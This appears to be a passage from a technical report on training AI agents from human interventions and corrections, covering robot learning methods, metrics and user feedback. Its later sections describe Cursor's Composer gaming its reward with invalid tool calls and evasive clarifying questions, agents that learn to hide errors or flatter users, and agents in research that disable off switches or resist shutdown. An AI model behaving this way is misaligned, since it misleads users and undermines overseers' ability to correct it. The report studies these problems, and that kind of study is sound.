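For every recorded step, with or without a takeover, the program also moves Q(s, a) towards γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), which is the Q-learning update without the reward. This spreads the labels to situations where nobody intervened. With γ = 0.9, a step that leads to a situation where the person's action is worth 1 becomes worth 0.9, and the step before it becomes worth 0.81. The values can't keep growing as the person keeps driving, because each label is fixed at 1.

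However, the action that led into the trouble also comes just before the takeover, so by this arithmetic it gets up to 0.9, whereas RLIF would give it −1. Proxy value propagation mainly teaches the agent to recover from trouble, while RLIF teaches it to avoid trouble. Peng and colleagues report that their method learned much faster than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on several driving and navigation tasks. In Xue and colleagues' driving test with inexperienced supervisors, proxy value propagation had a success rate of 17%, about the same as RLIF.

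*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) added direct imitation of the person's actions and trained two real robots. A wheeled delivery robot learned to travel down a corridor using camera images, and it and a four-legged robot each learned to follow a person. Each task took 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision. The delivery robot got past stationary obstacles in 85% of 20 trials, compared with 50% for behavioural cloning on a similar amount of human data. When the person turned sharply, which had not happened in training, the four-legged robot kept following in every trial, while the cloned policy always failed.

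The real-robot experiments compared the method only with behavioural cloning. Its advantage may therefore come from collecting corrections where the robot goes wrong, which HG-DAgger also does, rather than from the negative labels. The method also assumes that the person's actions are optimal, a stronger assumption than RLIF's.

### How good people's corrections are

Teegavarapu and colleagues found that interventions were often poor. They measured the ratio of the number of steps to the goal after a person's action to the number after the best action. This ratio averaged 3.16 for interventions and 1.91 for demonstrations, where 1 is optimal. In 30% of takeovers, the person left the arm further from its goal than before. Even so, the person's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. The remaining corrections would count as α-informative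 feedback only with some slack.

People's corrections also differed from the actions the agent's final policy preferred in the same situations, and the reference agent rated the policy's actions at least as highly. Teegavarapu and colleagues think the person and the agent had often settled on different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. Each succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time, so neither was simply wrong, but an agent that had to copy the person would be pulled between the two solutions.

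Their own method, Q-OIL, therefore treats a correction as a suggestion of what to try. It gives a reward for completing the task, plus a small bonus b for each step under the person's control. The bonus could cause the same problem as Peng and colleagues' +1. If b is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, an ordinary value estimate would pass 0.45 back to the action that made the person take over.

Q-OIL avoids this with two value estimates. The first, Q_task, learns only from the task reward. The second, Q_opt, guides the agent's choices, and training moves it towards

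r + b + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

where b is 0 unless the person was in control. The next situation enters through Q_task, which contains no bonuses, so the bonus stays with the person's action. In simulation, success stayed about the same for values of b from 0.01 to 0.5. With a single estimate, it fell as the bonus grew. As the agent improves and people step in less, bonuses become rarer in the data, and the task reward increasingly determines what it learns.

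On two real tasks for a two-armed robot, Teegavarapu and colleagues compared Q-OIL with the same method without the bonus, which still imitated the corrections to some extent. Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of trials, and the other method never did. When pouring coffee beans from a test tube, Q-OIL succeeded in 70% of trials and the other method in 30%, with ten trials each. With Q-OIL, people also had to control the robot for fewer of the training steps, 18% instead of 25% for the bottle and 11% instead of 24% for the beans. The bottle results seem to come from a single training run per method, so part of the difference could be luck. Unlike RLIF, Q-OIL needs a way to detect success, which a designer may not have for a task such as writing a good e-mail.

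## How fast the agent learns and what its average reward shows

A developer who says that an agent's training has "converged" could mean that the policy has stopped changing, that the average reward has levelled off, that people rarely have to step in, or that the agent now does the task well. Each of these can happen without the others.

### Four meanings of convergence

A policy can stop changing while its output is still poor, as happens with the preference perceptron if the user never corrects a certain kind of error. It can also keep changing after its output is as good as it will get, for example by switching between "Friday works" and "Friday is fine".

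An agent whose average reward has stopped rising may still improve with more training. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, trained a two-armed robot to plug in a phone charger, with a reward of 1 for each completed attempt, so the average reward per attempt was the success rate. Before this training, the robot succeeded in 90% of trials. With a competing method called RLT, the success rate rose early on, then levelled off below 90%, and was 58% at the end of the planned training. With about three times as much data, RLT reached 97%.

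Interventions can also be rare when an agent performs poorly. On the same task, people controlled a robot trained with the imitation method DAgger for 7.8% of its training steps, compared with 12.2% for BEE. But the DAgger robot succeeded in 63% of trials, and the BEE robot in all of them. Zhao and colleagues caution that intervention rates aren't directly comparable between methods.

Mathematical guarantees usually cover only some of these meanings. The 1/√T bound for coactive learning limits average regret, which measures how well the agent does the task, but it doesn't show that the agent's weights ever settle. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) shows that under certain conditions its algorithm, COACH, settles at a local optimum. This is a policy that no small change would improve, though a very different policy might be much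 better.

### Episodes, minutes and responses

Learning speed can be measured in episodes (attempts at the task), minutes of human time, or human responses. Suppose one e-mail assistant learns from picks and needs 600 e-mails, at five seconds a pick, while another learns from rewrites and needs 50 e-mails, at two minutes each. The second needs a twelfth as many e-mails and responses but takes 100 minutes of the user's time instead of 50. With robots, people may spend most of their time watching. RLIF's peg-fitting arm trained for about 20 minutes, and its operator had to pay attention throughout, even if they rarely stepped in.

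Islam, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning*, measured learning speed in episodes. They simulated five drones defending an airport's restricted zone against an enemy drone that approaches by a random route. Eleven people supervised a trained agent flying the defending drones and corrected it by setting new waypoints. The researchers kept 500 episodes that the defenders won. They trained new agents from scratch, drawing 30% of the training samples from these episodes and the rest from the new agents' own experience.

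The new agents passed 80% success within 1,000 episodes, while agents without this data took 5,000 or more (elsewhere the paper gives 3,500 for the same baseline). The corrected episodes also worked better than 500 winning episodes that people flew alone or 500 that the trained agent flew. The corrected episodes covered more of the airspace, which Islam and colleagues think explains the advantage.

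The 1,000 episodes don't include the training the agent needed before anyone could correct it, or the time people spent correcting it. Each person spent 30 to 40 minutes on corrections, roughly six hours across all participants, to save several thousand simulated episodes that needed no human attention. That time would probably be well spent with real drones, but not in simulation. Participants found correcting less mentally demanding and less frustrating than flying all five drones, but they did the flying first, so practice may explain some of the difference.

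In *GUIDE* (2024), Zhang, Ji and colleagues fixed the amount of human time instead. Fifty people with no training in the tasks or the algorithm each watched an agent for ten minutes, moving a mouse over a scale to rate its behaviour from moment to moment. The program added these ratings to the game's reward and trained a second network to predict them. That network then supplied the ratings in the person's place for another ten minutes.

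In two maze games, one about finding treasure and the other about catching an opponent, agents trained with human feedback had success rates up to 30% higher than those of the same algorithm without feedback. They also matched that algorithm's performance in half the training time. In a bowling game, there was little difference between the two. All the tests used conditions that weren't part of training.

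The agent without feedback used no human time at all, so GUIDE was faster by the clock but needed more human effort. It also used far more responses than a method with two keys, because it read a rating at every step, although moving a mouse takes so little effort that the number hardly matters. Results also depended on the trainer. The 15 people who did best on tests of skills such as reflexes and mental rotation trained better agents than the average participant. (The paper gives the correlation between test ranking and agent performance as 7.522, which must be an error, because a correlation can't exceed 1.)

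### Human effort in two robot studies from 2026

BEE starts from a large pretrained model that proposes arm movements based on camera images and an instruction. That model stays fixed, and a small network learns to adjust its proposals. When an operator takes over, BEE stores both the proposal and the operator's movement. It then trains a correction model to predict how the operator would change a proposal and how much such changes vary in each joint.

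Training pushes the average of (aᵢ − âᵢ)²/σᵢ² below a fixed limit. Here aᵢ is the adjusted movement of a joint, âᵢ is the predicted corrected movement, and σᵢ is the predicted spread of people's corrections. On the charger task, the largest spread was about three times the smallest, so the same deviation would count roughly nine times as much on the most consistently corrected joint as on the least. The agent has more freedom to follow the reward where people's corrections vary more.

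Every method got 90 episodes on each real task and 45 on the simulated one. The table gives success rates and the share of training steps under human control, both as percentages.

| Task | Success before training | RLT: success | RLT: human control | BEE: success | BEE: human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a charger | 90.0 | 58.3 | 22.5 | 100.0 | 12.2 |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0.0 | 21.7 | 62.1 | 85.0 | 17.0 |
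| Aligning a cloth | 36.7 | 73.3 | 85.3 | 90.0 | 65.3 |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3 | 76.7 | 26.2 | 90.0 | 27.4 |

BEE averaged 91.2% success and RLT 57.5%, though RLT needed slightly less human control on the bowl task. A third method, DSRL, used no human interventions during training. Its 93.3% success on the charger task was close to the best result, but it reached only 13.3% on the snack task.

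The human-control figures include only the steps a person took over during online training. They exclude time spent watching, about 20 episodes of corrections collected beforehand, and the 200 to 900 demonstrations per task used to train the starting model. On three tasks, an operator also pressed a button to mark completed attempts. Zhao and colleagues measured training length in episodes, not minutes. Seventy snack-hanging episodes of 30 to 60 seconds each would take 35 to 70 minutes, and a person would be in control for about 6 to 12 of those minutes.

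*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reduced human control much further by automating most takeovers. A scheduling network selects either the learning policy or one of two aids to control the robot. One aid steers the arm back towards a recorded successful movement, and the other runs programmed motions such as opening the gripper and retrying a grasp. A person takes over only for safety. Across five real tasks, the trained policies succeeded in 89.67% of trials, compared with 83.67% for HIL-SERL, in which an operator makes the routine corrections. People controlled 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 54.03% for HIL-SERL.

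However, the aids and the human operator together still controlled 56.04% of the steps, about the same share as the operator did in HIL-SERL. Training took 29 to 131 minutes per task. In the shortest run, for inserting a USB connector, people controlled 0.96% of the 18,000 steps. That is about 17 seconds of human control, but someone had to be available for all 29 minutes. The programmed motions presumably took work to prepare too. Success fell to 0 on both tasks where Lin and colleagues removed them.

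An earlier version, UniIntervene, succeeded at wiping a whiteboard in 90% of trials, compared with 86.67% for the later version. That difference is two trials out of 60, so it may be chance. But people controlled 10.90% of UniIntervene's training steps, compared with 0.01% of the later version's.

When a policy gets this much help, its success during training is weak evidence of how well it works alone. The scheduler therefore makes it work unassisted at intervals, and Lin and colleagues also tested it at several points in training. On a task that involved moving a ring, the policy's success rate without help rose from 0 to 88.33%, and its share of control rose from 35.78% to 90.51%. In this case, the policy did perform better as it received less help, but the separate tests were needed to show this.

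HIL-SERL scored 0% in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, where it had to learn two tasks from scratch in 45 or 90 episodes. A method's ranking can therefore depend heavily on the tasks, the number of training episodes and the starting model.

### When reward rises and accepted suggestions fall

Suppose an assistant has 100 opportunities to make a suggestion before an update and 100 after it. As in Cursor's example, it receives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent.

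| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 50 | 25 |
| Accepted | 20 | 16 |
| Rejected | 30 | 9 |
| Total reward | 7.5 | 9.75 |
| Reward per suggestion | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Reward per opportunity | 0.075 | 0.0975 |

Reward per suggestion more than doubles, mainly because the assistant makes half as many suggestions. An assistant that made only one suggestion in 100 opportunities, and was certain to have it accepted, would score 0.75, the highest possible, but be almost useless. Reward per opportunity is a better measure because it includes the times the assistant suggests nothing. It rises by 30%, but the user accepts four fewer suggestions.

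Whether the user is better off depends on how much avoiding 21 rejections is worth. If an accepted suggestion saves three seconds and a rejected one wastes one, as the rewards imply, the total time saved rises from 30 seconds to 39. If an accepted suggestion saves six seconds and a rejected one still wastes one, the total falls from 90 to 87. The totals are equal when an accepted suggestion saves 5.25 seconds. Cursor's higher accept rate also came with fewer suggestions, so it doesn't by itself show that users were better off.

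An average can also change when the agent doesn't. Suppose people accept 80% of the agent's drafts for routine e-mails and 30% of its drafts for delicate ones. If the two kinds are equally common, the overall acceptance rate is 55%. If people start writing most of the delicate replies themselves, so that 90% of the remaining drafts are routine, the rate rises to 75%. An improving agent's average could also fall if people set it more ambitious tasks as they gained experience. Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, suggest that experienced users do set more ambitious tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

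### How people's responses change during training

Many convergence proofs assume that an action in a given situation always has the same chance of getting the same response. But people's responses can change as they tire, come to trust the agent, or start comparing it with something else.

*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites several studies in which people gave less feedback over time, and reports that less of it was positive. The survey discusses this as fatigue, but MacGlashan and colleagues point out that people may also give less feedback because the agent has changed. Some trainers leave before the agent has finished learning. According to *DQN-TAMER* (2018), earlier algorithms learned less well when feedback stopped.

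If a tired person skips responses at random and the agent ignores silence, learning mostly just slows down. But many reward schemes give silence a score. Suppose an e-mail assistant makes an error in 20 of every 100 messages and gets −1 for a correction and 0 otherwise. Its average reward is −0.16 when the user corrects 80% of the errors, but rises to −0.08 when the user tires and corrects only 40%, even though the assistant makes just as many errors.

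A user who catches only 40% of errors is also below the 50% that RLIF's guarantee requires. The assistant may still learn in the right direction as long as the user corrects bad messages more often than good ones. In coactive learning, missed errors can add slack, so the average regret may stop falling.

The evidence on trust comes from ordinary use of Claude Code, whose users approve 97% of its requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic suggests that reviewing requests can become a habit, but adds that most are probably for safe, routine commands. The company was arguing for a mode with less manual review, so it had a reason to emphasise habit.

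The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt it more often, especially during complex tasks. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for problems. Part of the difference may arise because people who distrust an agent stop using it.

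The agent can't learn anything from an approval that the user would have given to any action. Interruptions are informative, but they come from the situations that users chose to watch, so the agent gets no careful judgment of the rest. Collecting more responses of the same kind won't fix this. A developer could instead ask for a careful review of a random one in twenty actions and use the average rating to estimate the quality of all the agent's actions.

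MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge an action against the agent's recent performance. Online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same passable route, which avoided the forbidden squares but wasn't the shortest. People rated the dog's first step in that round on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was 9.8 for dogs that had behaved badly, −18.3 for those that had behaved passably and −10.8 for those that had behaved well, so on average people rated the step positively only when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior.

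A proof that treats feedback as a fixed reward doesn't apply to people who respond like this. The guarantee for COACH does, provided that the feedback equals the action's advantage. But the average feedback then shows nothing about how good the policy is:

Σₐ π(a | s) · A(s, a) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Q(s, a) − V(s) = 0

Suppose an agent chooses between replies worth 1 and 3. If it picks each half the time, its average value is 2 and the advantages are −1 and 1. If it later picks the better reply 90% of the time, its average value is 2.8 and the advantages are −1.8 and 0.2. In both cases the advantages average 0 when weighted by how often the agent picks each reply. If people instead compared the agent with last week's version, their feedback would be positive on average while it improved and neutral once it stopped improving, whatever level it had reached.

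An algorithm can unlearn good behaviour if it interprets a smaller reward as a sign that the trainer values the behaviour less. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving it many rewards in quick succession, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When the robot saw both, it correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it one more reward. The robot then drove forward, because that single, smaller reward had lowered TAMER's estimate of how much the trainer valued staying still. With COACH, any positive feedback strengthens the action.

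GUIDE's substitute for the trainer could become outdated in a similar way, because it learns from ratings that people gave early in the agent's training. Zhang and colleagues themselves note that people's criteria often change during training.

### What a trial should report

A trial should measure the task's outcome independently of the training signal. BEE's cloth-aligning result doesn't fully meet this standard, because the same image-recognition system supplied the reward and determined which test attempts counted as successes. If that system got the cloth's position wrong, the robot could learn to exploit the error and still pass the test. A trial of the e-mail assistant could check whether meetings took place without clashes, and could ask people to rate replies without telling them which version wrote each one. It should also report how many suggestions were useful and how much time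 they saved, since approval can rise while the benefit to users falls.

Human time should include the time people spend watching, correcting, recording demonstrations, programming any aids and marking successes. The number of responses should be reported separately. A robot that needs 17 seconds of control in half an hour saves little labour if its operator can't leave the room. Having one person supervise ten robots would save much more, but a trial would have to test whether that's possible.

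The number of people also matters. Zhang and colleagues found that most earlier studies of live feedback had fewer than ten participants, who often included the designers. Zhao and colleagues leave training with several operators to future work.

When the agent serves people directly, the developer should keep some users' responses out of the training data. With 1,000 users, a developer could train on the responses of 800, then randomly give half of the other 200 the new version and half the old one. Each person should keep the same version, because their standards may adapt to it. Running the comparison for several weeks would show whether people make fewer corrections because the work improves or because they stop checking. An assistant that adapts to one person also needs a test on that person's later e-mails, since other users' responses can't show how well it has learned that person's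 taste.

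## When the agent avoids correction instead of error

A designer who penalises corrections wants the agent to make fewer errors. But users can only correct the errors they notice. Leaving false alarms aside, and assuming that users correct everything they notice,

P(correction) = P(error) × P(notice | error)

If the e-mail assistant makes an error in 20% of its messages and the user notices 90% of the errors, the user corrects 18% of the messages. At −1 per correction, the average reward per message is −0.18. Halving either the error rate or the share of errors the user notices raises it to −0.09.

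These changes affect the user very differently. Suppose an error takes one minute of the user's time if the user corrects it and ten if the user misses it. Over 100 messages, the user originally lost 38 minutes to errors. Halving the error rate cuts this to 19 minutes, while halving the share of errors the user notices raises it to 119.

An agent can learn to avoid correction without planning to hide its mistakes. If users miss more errors in long, polished replies than in short ones, training penalises the long replies less often, and they become more common. The incentive to avoid correction is strongest on tasks the agent does badly. Lowering the share of errors that users notice by one percentage point raises the average reward by 0.002 when the error rate is 20% and by 0.008 when it is 80%.

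Careful reviews of randomly chosen messages can show whether the agent is making fewer errors or only avoiding correction. If users correct 9% of messages and reviewers find errors in 20%, users are noticing only 45% of the errors.

### Two shortcuts in Composer's training

Jackson and colleagues describe two ways that Cursor's Composer learned to avoid penalties. One was to make invalid tool calls, such as a broken command to read a file. The training program originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail, and those failures never earned a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

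The policy update from the first section may explain why invalid calls became more common even though discarded examples produce no update. If real attempts at a hard task succeed 20% of the time, with a reward of +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, their average reward is −0.6, and training makes them less likely. Since the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, the probability of an invalid call can then rise even though nothing rewards it.

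The second shortcut was to ask clarifying questions. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions instead. Jackson and colleagues explain that a quirk in the reward meant this incentive never reversed, so without a fix the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor spotted the problem through its own monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the behaviour. Jackson and colleagues don't describe the change.

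Asking a question is often the right choice. Suppose a wrong edit wastes five minutes of the user's time and answering a question takes 20 seconds. If the request is ambiguous and the answer raises the chance of a correct edit from 60% to 90%, the question saves 90 seconds on average, far more than the 20 it takes to answer. If the answer raises the chance only to 62%, the question saves six seconds on average, for a net loss of 14. A reward that gives both questions 0 doesn't distinguish useful questions from avoidance. A designer could instead subtract reward for the user's time and credit each question with the result of the edit that follows.

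Counting an agent's questions doesn't show whether it is avoiding correction or error either. In 500,000 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, the agent asked for clarification more often as tasks became more complex, according to figure captions from an Anthropic study that MarketNews reposted. Users also interrupted more often, but their interruptions increased more slowly than the agent's questions. Complex requests are probably more ambiguous, which would justify more questions, but an agent also has the most to gain by delaying on them.

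### Do real users make reward hacking harder?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will object. Each attempted hack therefore helps developers find a flaw in the training system.

Simulated training certainly has this problem. Cursor reports unexpected reward hacking by a later model, Composer 2.5. Part of that model's training was to rebuild features deleted from existing software, with automatic tests supplying the reward. But the argument about live users depends on the reward truly capturing what users want, a condition that Jackson and colleagues state themselves. That requires users to notice the failure and the training data to record that they did. If the agent makes errors 20% of the time, users notice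 90% of them and half of those are recorded, the penalty rate is again 9%.

Both of Composer's shortcuts got past this condition. Users could probably see that a task with an invalid tool call had gone wrong, but the training program discarded the example. A clarifying question may have looked reasonable to the user who received it. The reward didn't reflect the problem, and Cursor's engineers caught it only through the overall rate of editing.

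The argument works best for failures that users see quickly. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit, so a flaw that surfaces a month later is unlikely to affect the reward for the edit that caused it. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks and receive less frequent feedback, based on complete results. That could expose more failures if users check the results.

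### Agents that ignore interruptions

Researchers had studied agents that resist correction well before Composer. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes three approaches: making the agent indifferent to being stopped, making it behave as if nobody will stop it, and making it uncertain about its goal so that it can learn something from being stopped.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong proposed making the agent behave as if interruptions won't happen. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Ignoring walking time, going out now earns 0.5 on average, so the interruptions lead the robot to learn to stay indoors even though it has made no error.

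The solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's policy rather than as part of the task. An agent is safely interruptible if it still learns the policy that would be best without any further interruptions. Q-learning already has this property, because its update uses the estimated value of the best next action, whatever the robot actually does next. SARSA, a related algorithm, uses the next action that takes place, including one that a person imposes. With γ = 0.9, and counting only the next box, going outside is worth 0.9 under Q-learning and 0.45 under SARSA, so only the Q-learning robot prefers it to sorting. Orseau and Armstrong repair SARSA by replacing the imposed action in the update with one drawn from the agent's own policy.

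The proof assumes a finite task in which the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. Constant interruptions could prevent this, so the theorem allows some of them to fail during training. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, an interruption fails with probability 1/log t at step t. At step one million, an interruption would still have about a 7% chance of failing, a rate that a safety driver would be unlikely to accept.

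The main objection to training on corrections is that the theorem also assumes a correct reward for the task, separate from the interruptions. RLIF breaks this assumption by giving the agent a reward of −1 for provoking a takeover. Even an agent trained with Q-learning will then learn to avoid takeovers, because that is the task its reward describes. If the designer removes the penalty, the agent stops learning to avoid interruptions, but it also stops learning from them. Orseau and Armstrong warn that discarding the interrupted episodes is likely to introduce its own bias, much as discarding invalid calls did for Composer.

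### What agents learn when someone overrides their actions

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to any process that replaces the action an agent chose. Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms on two small grid tasks. In one, a supervisor might permanently stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In the other, the agent could get a small reward by drinking whisky, after which random moves replaced 90% of the moves it chose.

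| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual SARSA | No | Yes |
| Empirical SARSA | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Virtual SARSA updates its estimates using the next action its policy would have chosen, while empirical SARSA uses the next action that took place. Evolution strategies vary the whole policy and keep the variants that collect the most reward. An algorithm that accounts for overrides avoids the whisky but also disables the switch. One that ignores overrides leaves the switch alone but doesn't avoid the whisky. A designer can get the right behaviour in both tasks by treating the whisky's effect as part of the environment, but has to know in advance which overrides the agent should plan for.

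Virtual SARSA leaves the switch alone even though it is on-policy. This is a counterexample to earlier researchers' suspicion that off-policy algorithms ignore overrides and on-policy ones don't.

In a third test, the reward had a flaw that the agent could exploit, and a supervisor stopped the agent when a check showed it doing so. Q-learning kept trying to exploit the flaw and getting stopped, for a reward of −3. Evolution strategies found a policy that exploited the flaw but still passed the check, which earned the most reward. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning arguably preferable because its repeated failures make the flaw obvious.

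Their convergence proofs cover agents that store a separate estimate for every action in every situation and keep trying them all, and large neural networks do neither. A more serious limitation for the systems in this report is that Langlois and Everitt don't characterise policy gradients, the family of methods Cursor uses for Tab. They tested a basic version on a one-step problem, found that it behaved differently from the other four algorithms, and left the explanation to future work. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether such methods can easily be made safe to interrupt.

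Leaving the off switch alone is also a weak standard, because an agent can meet it and still make people less likely to use the switch. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) discusses a stricter definition by Carey and Everitt, which also rules out inappropriately influencing the decision to shut the agent down.

### The off-switch game

An agent might also want people to correct it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot that wants to maximise a person's utility but is unsure whether an action would help. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person, who knows the action's utility u, either lets it proceed or switches it off, which is worth 0. The robot's incentive to wait is

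Δ = E[h(u) · u] − max{E[u], 0}

where h(u) is the probability that the person lets the action proceed.

Suppose the e-mail assistant estimates that a draft has a 70% chance of saving the user six minutes and a 30% chance of wasting ten. Sending it at once is worth 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 10 = 1.2 minutes. If the user will stop every bad draft and no good one, waiting is worth 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 minutes, so Δ, the gain from waiting, is 3 minutes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is never negative when the person chooses rationally, and that it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes. The robot can then infer from a correction that it has avoided a loss.

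People make mistakes, which weakens the incentive. In the example, if the user misjudges good and bad drafts equally often, the assistant should wait as long as this happens less than about 42% of the time. If the assistant is 95% sure that the draft is good, the limit falls to about 8%. When the robot's belief about u follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²,

Δ = σ² · E[h′(u)] − |μ| · P(C)

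Here h′(u) measures how quickly permission becomes more likely as utility rises, and P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is uncertain and the person is discerning, and less when it strongly expects the action to be good or bad. Sometimes the robot is right not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't let its toddler passenger switch it off on the way to preschool.

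Designers can't just make the agent as uncertain as possible, because an agent that underrates its own knowledge is less useful. It loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from.

The result assumes that feedback has no downside, that there is only one decision, and that the person's choice is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source, and then decide.

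The main objection concerns errors in the agent's own model. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) describes an agent with a 10% chance of a sign error in its model of the person's reward. In half of the cases with this error, the agent takes an action that reduces the person's reward by 50 and ignores the instruction to shut down, because continuing is better according to its model. These cases lower the average reward by 2.5, while the person can never gain more than 2, so no instructions can make the agent worth using. Forcing the agent to obey the shutdown instruction raises the average to 0.9, unless the agent can avoid the situations in which the instruction works. The off-switch result fails when the agent's model is wrong, which is also when a shutdown button is most useful. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) adds that agents might not value learning,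 or might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences.

Even with a correct model and a rational person, the agent may have reason not to wait if it and the person each know something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. Code for 1.0 is worth 3 on 1.0 and −1 on 2.0. Code for 2.0 is worth −5 on 1.0 and 5 on 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely.

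If the assistant always asks, the user's best response is to say yes only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. Not asking helps the user here but removes a chance to correct the assistant. Telling the user which version the code suits would solve the problem. Garber and colleagues show that the person can always make the decision if the agent can communicate everything it has observed. Partial communication is less reliable and can make the agent defer less.

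### Correction as a cost

In the off-switch game, a correction doesn't in itself reduce the agent's payoff. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which argues that agents can come to treat human override as a penalty, accepts that this doesn't apply to an agent that learns from being overridden. It limits the claim to agents that treat their goal as settled and see intervention as interference that has no corrective value.

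An agent trained on a fixed penalty for corrections nearly fits that description. If the e-mail assistant's only reward is −1 per correction, proposing the draft and waiting earns −0.3 on average, while sending it without asking earns 0. If the reward is instead the user's utility in minutes minus a penalty c for each correction, waiting earns 4.2 − 0.3c on average and sending earns 1.2. The assistant then prefers to wait if c is below 10, the harm in minutes that a correction prevents.

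An agent also gains more from avoiding correction when its discount factor γ is higher. Suppose it expects a correction every ten steps on average, each with a reward of −1. Escaping all future corrections is worth 1 with γ = 0.9 and 10 with γ = 0.99. *The Shutdown Problem* proves a related result, that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more to do so.

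One response is to split the reward into several. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can satisfy five standard criteria for accepting correction in every environment of a certain class, which includes environments where the agent can tamper with its own reward. The paper proposes separate rewards in a strict order of priority, so that the agent considers the task only after it has met the safety requirements. For the e-mail assistant, preserving the user's chance to review a message could come before any reward for getting the message accepted. Someone would still have to specify what counts as a fair chance.

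A developer can also use corrections only to estimate the user's utility, as the preference perceptron does. Such an agent learns nothing from an error that the user misses, but it doesn't gain from the error either. The incentive to avoid correction returns if the developer counts corrections to choose which version of the agent to release.

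## How training on approval can produce flattery

An agent that earns reward when users accept its work can gain by writing what they want to hear. For example, a user who delivered a report late has to answer the client's complaint, and tells the assistant that the client is being unreasonable. The assistant could draft an apology with a new date, or a reply that blames the client for changing the brief. The user may prefer the second draft, even though they could lose the client by sending it. If the agent also loses reward for corrections, it can gain by making its errors harder to notice.

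### What counts as flattery

Flattery, which most researchers call sycophancy, is saying or proposing what wins approval instead of what is true or useful to the person. The term describes the result, so an agent can flatter without intending to please.

A polite draft can thank the client for their patience and still admit the delay. If the user likes short e-mails, a short draft is better partly because it suits their taste. If the client did change the brief twice, a draft that mentions this agrees with the user honestly. A draft becomes flattery when it blames the client only because the user would like that to be true.

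One way to detect flattery is to change what the user seems to want and keep everything else the same. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five AI assistants by asking them to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems. Compared with when the user gave no opinion, the comments were often more positive when the user claimed to like a text and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. The texts were the same, so the assistants were responding to the user's opinion. The test works less well for questions of fact, because a user's opinion can be evidence. For example, someone who has dealt with a client for years may be right that the client's complaint is a bluff.

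Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, first label the user's claim, for example as valid, invalid, contested or impossible to verify. A language model then marks the reply as "inappropriate agreement" only if it fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Strongly challenging a valid claim counts as a separate error. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 examples. The measure covers only agreement, so it would miss an agent that wins approval by overstating the quality of its own work.

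### A toy case

Suppose the frank draft, the apology, is worth 1.0 to the user, and the flattering draft is worth 0.2. Users accept the frank draft 60% of the time and the flattering one 80% of the time. The agent gets a reward of 1 when a user accepts its draft and 0 otherwise. At first, it writes each draft half the time.

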